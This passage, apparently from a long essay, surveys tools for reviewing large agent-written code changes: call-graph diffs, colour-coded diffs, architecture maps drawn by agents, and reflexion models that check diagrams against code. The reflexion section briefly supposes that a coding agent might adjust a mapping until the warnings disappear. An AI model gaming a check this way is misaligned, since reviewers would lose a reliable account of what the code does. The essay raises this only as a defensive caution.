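Repetition caused a different problem. One pull request contained nearly identical functions for several databases, and CG-Diff also showed some functions more than once because several other functions called them. One reviewer couldn't always tell the two kinds of repetition apart, and believed the programmer had duplicated a function that existed only once. He could have complained about correct code as a result.

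Easier navigation didn't visibly improve understanding. After each review, participants summarised the pull request, said how they would split it into smaller changes, and chose an order for reading it again. The results were similar with both tools, though seven people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

The choice of pull requests may have both helped and hurt the call graph in the comparison. The researchers chose ones that referred to little code outside the change, which suits a tool that shows only changed functions. But one of the two had ten changed functions in nine groups, which left the call graph very little structure to show. Each group starts with a function that no other changed function calls, so at most one of the ten could have been below another in the outline.

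The experiment also doesn't show whether CG-Diff helps people find defects. Gyawali and colleagues told participants they were studying how people made sense of a change, not how many problems they could identify. The researchers suggest that CG-Diff could be useful for pull requests written by agents, since the reviewer often doesn't know the code, but this hasn't been tested.

### Colouring the kinds of change

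A tool can also add information to a diff without moving anything. *ChangePrism* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2025) uses colours to separate kinds of change that an ordinary diff shows in the same red and green. Added lines are green, removed lines red and modified lines yellow. Blue marks refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and purple marks small edits with a recognisable purpose, such as putting a line inside a condition. A narrow strip beside each file shows where the colours appear.

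This could save time when reviewing a large change where an agent has mostly moved and renamed things. The reviewer could skim the blue parts and concentrate on the rest. The researchers demonstrate the tool on one real change but haven't tested it with users.

Their own example shows why skimming could be risky. The tool labels the addition of the Java keyword `synchronized` to a method as a refactoring. But `synchronized` stops two parts of a running program from using the method on the same object at once, so it can change how the program behaves and even make it freeze. Ordinary programs with fixed rules assigned that label, so diagrams made by such programs can also mislead a reader about what matters.

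### Rasoi's maps before and after a change

CG-Diff and ChangePrism both stay close to the code. *Rasoi* describes a higher-level tool that maps a project's main parts and the connections between them. After a coding agent changes the project, Rasoi colours the parts and connections that are new, modified or removed, and counts them in a short summary.

The map has several levels, based on a common scheme called the C4 model. The top level shows the whole system and the outside services it uses. Opening it shows the system's large parts, such as a web application or a database, and opening one of those shows its components. In the researchers' example, a developer asks for a confirmation email to be sent when customers submit a catering request. She expects changes in the parts that handle requests and notifications. If the login or payment part is also coloured, she can open it to see why.

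The coding agent draws these maps. A developer copies a set of rules into the agent's settings, and the rules require it to write a file listing the project's parts, the connections between them and their positions on the screen. The agent saves a new file for each version and runs a program to validate it. Rasoi then compares the new file with the previous one.

Rasoi computes the differences by fixed rules, but it compares two diagrams drawn by the model, not two versions of the code. If the agent mistakenly leaves a component out of the second diagram, Rasoi will show a deletion that never happened. If the agent deletes a safety check inside a component and copies the old description into the new diagram, Rasoi may show no change at all. The file gives each part a fixed identifier, which helps match parts across versions but doesn't make the descriptions true. The researchers report no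 measurement of how often the diagrams matched the code.

### A week with Rasoi

Nine graduate students and three engineers, all regular users of coding agents, used Rasoi for a week on their existing projects. These included a robotics simulator, an Android app and a large physics simulation written in Fortran. The researchers asked them about their experience every day and interviewed them at the end.

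Some of them noticed problems that they might otherwise have missed:

- **A lost warning sound:** One engineer asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. The summary showed one deletion, and he thought, "I didn't remove anything." The agent had removed a sound that warned users.
- **Forgotten scripts:** A student was extending a system for testing machine-learning models. The map helped her see that the agent hadn't updated the scripts that load and evaluate the models, which explained why the results had barely improved.
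- **Missing modules:** Another student asked for a web app to be split into modules, but the map showed no new parts. This made him suspicious before he had run the code, and when he ran it, it was broken.

In the last two cases, a map of the whole project has an advantage over a diff because it includes the unchanged parts. A diff omits a file that the agent should have changed but didn't, while a reader of the map may notice that the file has stayed the same colour.

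The missing modules also show how hard it is to interpret a map that an agent drew. The agent may never have created the modules, or it may have created them badly and then left them off the map. In the second case, the map was inaccurate but happened to raise a justified suspicion. The reviewer was right to investigate either way, but he had to read the code to find out which had happened.

The researchers have no comparable list of what people overlooked, because they didn't plant any faults in the projects or check for existing ones. They know only about the problems that participants noticed and mentioned. Daily questions about the tool may also have encouraged people to look for something to report.

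Participants were clearer about what the map lacked, and they wanted different things. The physicist found it "a bit too macro scale" for following how a change to the simulation's grid would affect its calculations of magnetic fields. An engineer moving a project from one database service to another wanted to know exactly which functions still used the old one. Each needed a view built around one kind of connection rather than more detail everywhere. The researchers recommend that future tools adapt the drawing to what the developer is trying to check.

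Eight of the twelve people agreed that the map was most useful at specific points, typically after a large change or a failed attempt to fix a bug, instead of throughout their work. But in the Vibe-GUIDE experiment, people often turned to the graph while the agent was still working.

Ten participants agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the project, while only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. The researchers prefer this result to the reverse. Their preference makes sense if the extra confidence was justified, but the study didn't measure how well participants understood the project. One engineer said that the map "gained my trust" by showing that the program's flow was still intact after a reorganisation, but a map of parts and connections can't show whether the code inside those parts still works.

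The researchers acknowledge that their study can't separate Rasoi's value from that of ordinary diffs, summaries written by the agent, or architecture diagrams that don't compare versions. The engineer with the Android app might have spotted the lost sound in a list of deleted lines, or in a sentence from the agent saying what it had removed.

### What each view can answer

The tools are easier to compare by the questions a reviewer might ask:

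| Question | Diff | CG-Diff | Rasoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly changed in this line? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which changed functions call each other? | Only by searching | Yes | Only between larger parts |
| Did the agent change something unrelated? | Yes, if the reader checks every file | Yes, but some changes are outside the outline | Yes, if the agent drew the change |
| Which unchanged parts could the change affect? | No | No | Some of them, if the agent drew the connections |
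| Did the agent fail to change something? | Only if the reader knows what to look for | Only if the reader knows what to look for | Sometimes, if an expected part has no colour |

Reviewers who use CG-Diff instead of GitHub's view lose very little, because they can still see the code. They mainly lose the familiar order and the certainty that they have reached the end.

A reviewer who skips the diff and reads only a map like Rasoi's loses much more. The map may mark a component as modified, but the change could be a corrected spelling mistake or a deleted security check. The map also leaves out conditions, numbers and most changes to settings. Without the diff, the reviewer has no account of the change that doesn't depend on the agent.

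It makes more sense to use the map to decide where to read first, as Chou and colleagues suggest for their live graph. One of Rasoi's participants looked at the overall shape of a collaborator's large pull request before choosing which parts to inspect closely.

The reviewer could still neglect the parts that the map leaves uncoloured, which is also a risk with Shihipar's colour-coded diffs. If so, whether the map improves the review overall depends on how often the important faults are in the highlighted parts, and nobody has measured that.

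### The experiment that nobody has run

The best evidence would come from a randomised experiment on large changes written by agents. Reviewers would get either the diff alone or the diff with a graph, and researchers would compare how many planted faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised. A third group with only the graph would show how much worse reviewers do without the diff.

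*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a similar planned experiment. Developers would review agents' changes using either the diff alone or the diff with one of three additions: the original prompt, a short explanation of the reasons for the change, or the full record of the agent's session. The experiment would measure defects found, false alarms, time taken, and whether developers were right to accept or reject each change. No group would see a graph, but the design could easily include one.

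Small faults are easier to find in a diff and structural ones in a graph, so researchers comparing the two could get almost any result by choosing the mix of faults. A fair test would use mistakes that agents actually make, in roughly the proportions they make them, and report the results for each kind separately.

The graph should also come from the agent that wrote the change, without anyone correcting it first. An experiment that supplied only faithful graphs, as Zhou and colleagues' did, would make graphs look more helpful than they are in real reviews.

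*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 studies published since 2015. Fourteen of the datasets from before large language models were about understanding changes, but only one since then has been. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets are about reviewing itself, including having models write the comments. These datasets are for testing software and aren't experiments on people, but the shift suggests that helping human reviewers understand a change has become a less popular research goal just as agents have given them more to review.

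The experiment would need many more participants than the studies of CG-Diff, which had seven, and Rasoi, which had twelve. If reviewers find a particular fault half the time with a diff, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. They would need fewer if each person reviewed several changes. The study of file order detected a difference with 106 people because the difference was larger, at 25 percentage points.

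## Checking a diagram against the code

Reviewers can check whether a particular diagram is accurate without waiting for such an experiment, by comparing its arrows with the code. A program can do most of the comparison. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan introduced this method in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995) for diagrams drawn by engineers. They observed that the box-and-arrow sketches on engineers' whiteboards were almost always inaccurate, and built a tool that shows where a sketch and the code disagree.

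### How a reflexion model works

The method has four steps:

1. An engineer draws the modules they expect the program to have and the links between them.
2. A program extracts the actual links from the source code, such as which functions call which.
3. The engineer writes a mapping, which is a list of rules that assign files or functions to the modules in the drawing.
4. The tool uses the mapping to turn links between functions into links between modules, and compares these with the drawing.

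If H is the set of expected links and S is the set of extracted links after mapping, the comparison gives three lists:

- **H ∩ S:** agreements, which are in both the drawing and the code.
- **S \ H:** unexpected links, which are in the code but not the drawing.
- **H \ S:** missing links, which are in the drawing but not the code.

In the researchers' main example, a developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory wanted to understand an unfamiliar one, NetBSD. NetBSD had about 250,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, and the extraction program found more than 15,000 calls. The developer needed only seven mapping rules because one rule can cover many files. One rule assigned every function in any file with "pager" in its name to a module called Pager.

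The comparison took 20 seconds. It showed calls from the file system to Pager that the developer hadn't drawn, and none of the calls he had expected in the other direction. Clicking an arrow listed the calls it represented, and from these he concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from Pager. He revised his inputs and compared again several times within an hour, not counting the time to extract the calls.

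### A comparison with numbers

The same method can check a diagram from a coding agent. The agent's diagram supplies H, and an ordinary program supplies S. Suppose that the agent in the refund example drew four links in its plan, including one from `Refund` to the shop's general `Mailer` interface. The program then finds five references between these modules in the finished code:

| Link | In the plan | References in the code | Result |
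|---|---|---|---|
| `Refund` → `Approval` | Yes | 1 | Agreement |
| `Refund` → `Payments` | Yes | 1 | Agreement |
| `AcmeMailer` → `Mailer` | Yes | 1 | Agreement |
| `Refund` → `Mailer` | Yes | 0 | Missing |
| `Refund` → `AcmeMailer` | No | 2 | Unexpected |

H and S have four links each and share three. The last two rows show that the refund code depends on one mail provider, which a reviewer can see without knowing the shop's conventions. The comparison would also catch bigger departures from the plan. If the agent had left out approval, the link from `Refund` to `Approval` would be missing.

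This comparison needs a drawing of what the agent intended, although such a drawing can mislead someone who reads it as a description of the code. An accurate drawing of the finished code would have an arrow from `Refund` to `AcmeMailer`, so all four links would agree and the comparison would not reveal the fault.

H should therefore come from a plan that a person approved before the agent started, and that plan should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Matthias has a second agent compare a plan's diagram with the plan's text, whereas this comparison uses fixed rules and includes the finished code.

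### Excel

The largest early use was at Microsoft, where an engineer was planning an experimental reorganisation of the spreadsheet program Excel. Excel's source had about 1.2 million lines of C and some 15,000 functions in 400 files, according to the University of Washington's *Case study*. The engineer's drawing had only 15 modules. The extracted model had 119,637 calls and references to shared data, and the mapping had 971 lines.

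The engineer ran the comparison several times a day for four weeks. An early version of the tool took 40 minutes per run, but Murphy and colleagues cut this to two to four minutes. The mapping then guided the work of separating components from the rest of the code.

Murphy and Notkin report in *Assisting an Experimental Reengineering of Excel with Reflexion Models* (1996) that the engineer assessed and planned the task faster and more confidently than seemed likely with conventional techniques. A University of Washington course slide quotes the engineer as saying that the method "allowed me to pinpoint the deviations". This is one person's experience, described by the method's inventors, and nobody did the same task without the method for comparison. It is still good evidence that the method can handle a very large program.

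The method sometimes finds no mismatches. When a company used it to compare a 6,000-line subsystem with design documents written before the code, every link matched.

### What the comparison misses

The comparison catches only one of the four faults in the refund code, the mail fault. It misses the threshold and login faults because they don't add or remove any links, and it misses the order fault because H and S don't record which call comes first.

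A different kind of link could catch the order fault. Murphy and colleagues point out that their tool can compare any relation between parts of a program, as long as the drawing and the extracted links describe the same relation. The plan could contain the link "`Approval` runs before `Payments`", and the extraction program could get the actual order from a log of a test refund. The comparison would show one missing link and one unexpected link, but it would catch the fault only in cases someone had tested.

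Some links exist only when the program runs. The `Refund` class receives its payments and approval objects from whatever code creates it, so nothing in `refund.py` names the `Payments` class. The table above assumes that the extraction program can identify the classes of these objects. A simpler program would report both links as missing, and a reviewer who sees many such false alarms may start to ignore the list. Failing to detect an unplanned link is worse, because the reviewer gets no warning.

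The mapping can also hide faults. Suppose the plan has a single box called "Mail", and the mapping puts everything in `mail.py` into it. Both `Mailer` and `AcmeMailer` are then part of "Mail", so the link from `Refund` agrees with the plan and the comparison finds nothing wrong. If the mapping leaves out a file, the tool ignores every link to and from it.

This is a problem if the agent writes the mapping as well as the code. Even without meaning to deceive anyone, an agent trying to make a check pass might adjust the mapping until the warnings disappear. A person under time pressure might do the same. It would help to settle the mapping before the agent changes any code, and to print a list of unmapped files with every result. The 1995 tool could already show which functions and calls the mapping left out.

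Reading 971 rules takes a lot of work, unlike reading seven. *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) notes that reflexion models and their successors require an architect to declare both the intended design and the mapping, and it explores generating the mapping automatically. It suggests that a tool could propose a mapping and then improve it with the architect's feedback. This seems a sensible way to divide the work if the architect actually reads the proposal.

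### How often models invent or omit parts

The value of checking depends on how often model-drawn diagrams are wrong, which few studies have measured well. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a systematic review, found that valid syntax is one of the most common measures. Studies tend to count correct and missing elements only when they have a reference diagram to compare with.

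Baryshnikov, Alekseev and Nikolenko (2026), in *Query2Diagram*, had two experts judge every node in 48 diagrams from each of several models. Each diagram answered a question about a single file of code, such as which events a component listens for. The experts marked nodes as necessary, helpful, irrelevant or invented:

| Model | Necessary nodes included | Invented nodes | Irrelevant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
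| GPT-4o | 181 of 312 (58%) | 0 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 234 of 312 (75%) | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 252 of 312 (81%) | 19 | 115 |
| The same Qwen model after training on corrected diagrams | 258 of 312 (83%) | 4 | 62 |

The total of 312 is based on the researchers' estimate, which uses the highest number of necessary nodes that any model found for each question. The true total may be higher, in which case every model missed more nodes than the table shows.

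Omissions were much more common than inventions, and they are harder for reviewers to catch. A reviewer can search the code for a suspicious name in a diagram, but has nothing to search for when a box is missing. These models are now old, and newer ones may include more. The researchers didn't assess the arrows systematically because it would have cost too much.

Văduva and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to draw diagrams of whole projects. Its class diagrams included 44.5% of the relevant elements in the code, and its sequence diagrams included 33.4%. About 8% of the relations in class diagrams and 13% in sequence diagrams had at least one end that the evaluation program couldn't find. These figures may understate how many parts the model invented, because the program also accepted an end that appeared only in another of the model's diagrams.

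Neither study shows how often language models draw a false arrow between two real parts, the error that a reflexion model is best at finding.

Drawings of plans have a related problem. In *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026), models and agents drew the structure of a system from a written specification. Valid drawings included 67% to 85% of the components in the reference design, but the models did much worse on the links between them. The researchers examined 233 of the missing links by hand and found that the specification at least partly implied 72% of them, while the other 28% couldn't be worked out from it.

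A reviewer who uses such a plan as H should therefore expect a long list of unexpected links, many of them caused by gaps in the plan rather than faults in the code. The NetBSD developer also had to revise his inputs. But adding a link to the plan only because the code contains it makes the plan a weaker test of the code, so the reviewer should have another reason for each addition.

Models also often draw diagrams with the wrong amount of detail. *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) compared 4,137 generated diagrams of 340 open-source projects with human-made ones. The models, again older ones, tended to draw individual pieces of code instead of the larger parts of the system. In a sample checked by people, even the best method produced diagrams with a suitable level of detail only half the time.

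Diagrams drawn by people aren't a perfect standard either. The researchers cite an earlier analysis in which 75% of such diagrams were never updated after they were created. If the code has changed since, a generated diagram could differ from the human-drawn one because it is more accurate.

### Letting a program find the parts and a model choose

In a mixed diagram, an ordinary program extracts parts or links, and a language model selects, groups or labels them. *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (Mancas, Ammam and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find the few classes that represent what a program is about, such as students and orders in a system for ordering school supplies.

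A program first extracts a full class diagram from the code, with 90 classes in that example. It then ranks the classes by how closely their names match the project's description. `SchoolAdmin` scores 0.60, and `XmlSerializer`, which deals with file formats, scores 0.08. But a class for displaying a screen scores 0.49 because its name includes the product's name, so a small language model goes down the list and decides which classes to keep. The finished diagram links its elements to the code they came from.

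The researchers report high precision and recall on ten projects with expert-made diagrams. The model chooses from a computed list of classes, so it has little opportunity to invent one, but it can omit an important one. The relations between classes are less certain because the model also helps decide them.

A diagram's text can be wrong even when the diagram links to the code. In *I ran 3 Claude Code architecture diagram tools on my repo* (November 2026), yahhi describes trying three tools on one project. Archify linked every box to exact lines of code, but one of its text cards had two errors. Floorplan got two of its user flows wrong. yahhi says both tools had written this text "from memory". The third tool, Understand Anything, produced a graph of 732 nodes in which yahhi found no errors. One person's check of one project can't establish which tool is the most accurate, particularly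 since yahhi could have missed errors in a graph that large.

### A change of 43 files in Radius

Radius is an open-source platform for describing and deploying cloud applications. Radius' *Day Two* (October 2026) gives an example of a routine request to an agent that results in a large change. A developer asks GitHub's Copilot to let customers of Online Boutique, a sample shop, see their past orders. A few minutes later, Copilot opens a pull request with 43 changed files and more than 7,000 added lines, including a new service, updates to two existing services, a page template, deployment settings and generated code.

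Even the original shop application is hard to understand. Radius' *Day One in an Unknown Repo* (2026) describes twelve folders of source code in five languages, plus several sets of deployment files. The developer therefore starts with a graph of the application's services, databases and connections, then moves to the code.

According to the Radius documentation, Copilot reads the source code and deployment files and writes a definition of the application in a file called `app.bicep`. Radius draws the graph from this definition. To show a change, it compares the graphs from two branches and marks the components and connections that the change adds, removes or modifies. So fixed rules produce the drawing and the comparison, but the components and connections they show come from Copilot's definition. In this example, Copilot also wrote the code under review.

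Rasoi, which compares two maps that an agent drew, has the same weakness and lacks an important safeguard that Radius has. According to Radius' *GitHub Copilot app integration*, Radius deploys the application from the same definition that the reviewer sees. If Copilot left the new order service out of the definition, Radius presumably wouldn't deploy the service, and somebody would soon notice that the feature didn't work.

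Deployment is less likely to expose a missing arrow. If the new service also reads customers' payment details from another service and Copilot doesn't list that connection, the feature might still work perfectly, and the reviewer would see nothing in the graph that suggests checking the payment data. The documentation includes an instruction to confirm that the graph has the connections users expect, and a button opens the source file behind each component. These help users check the arrows shown, but not find a missing one.

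A reflexion model could fill this gap. H would be the connections in the definition, and S would be a record of which services contact each other during a test. The request for payment details would then appear as an unexpected link. Recording a test would probably work better than reading the source code, because when services are written in five languages, the addresses they use to contact each other are often in settings files rather than in the source code. None of the four stages that Radius describes (modelling, planning, deploying and comparing versions) includes such a check.

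### What each kind of diagram costs

Drawing the diagram is usually the cheap part. Most of the cost is the time people spend setting up the tools and checking the result:

| Kind | Setting up and drawing | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | An extraction program for each language, then seconds or minutes per run | Links that exist only at run time, and which details matter |
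| Model-drawn | A prompt, then minutes and model fees for each drawing | Every box, arrow and label, and anything missing |
| Mixed | An extraction program as well as model fees | What the model left out, its labels and any links it added |

A reflexion model also requires someone to draw the expected links and write the mapping. This took about an hour for a NetBSD developer who wanted an overview, and was part of a four-week project for the Excel engineer, who needed much more detail.

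The model fees in yahhi's trial were modest. Understand Anything took 14 minutes and would have cost $13 at the model provider's standard prices. Archify took about an hour, including two failed runs and two corrections to its text. An hour of a professional programmer's attention costs far more than $13, so a diagram with fewer errors would be worth a slightly higher fee.

Mixed diagrams can reduce fees because ordinary code does more of the work. In Văduva and colleagues' system, the program that shortens the list of classes runs in milliseconds without a model. But each part of a detailed diagram then needs three or four separate model calls, and the system may draw 15 to 30 diagrams for a very large project.

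A mapping is more useful when a team reviews the same project every day. Once a person has written it, the tool can repeat the comparison for each pull request in seconds or minutes, and the reviewer only has to look at links that are new or missing. With a model-drawn diagram, the reviewer has to start from the beginning each time, because the model may choose different boxes or make a different mistake. The mapping does need some upkeep, since a rule that refers to `mail.py` stops working when someone renames the file. For a single look at an unfamiliar project, a model's drawing and half an hour with the code may be a better use of time.
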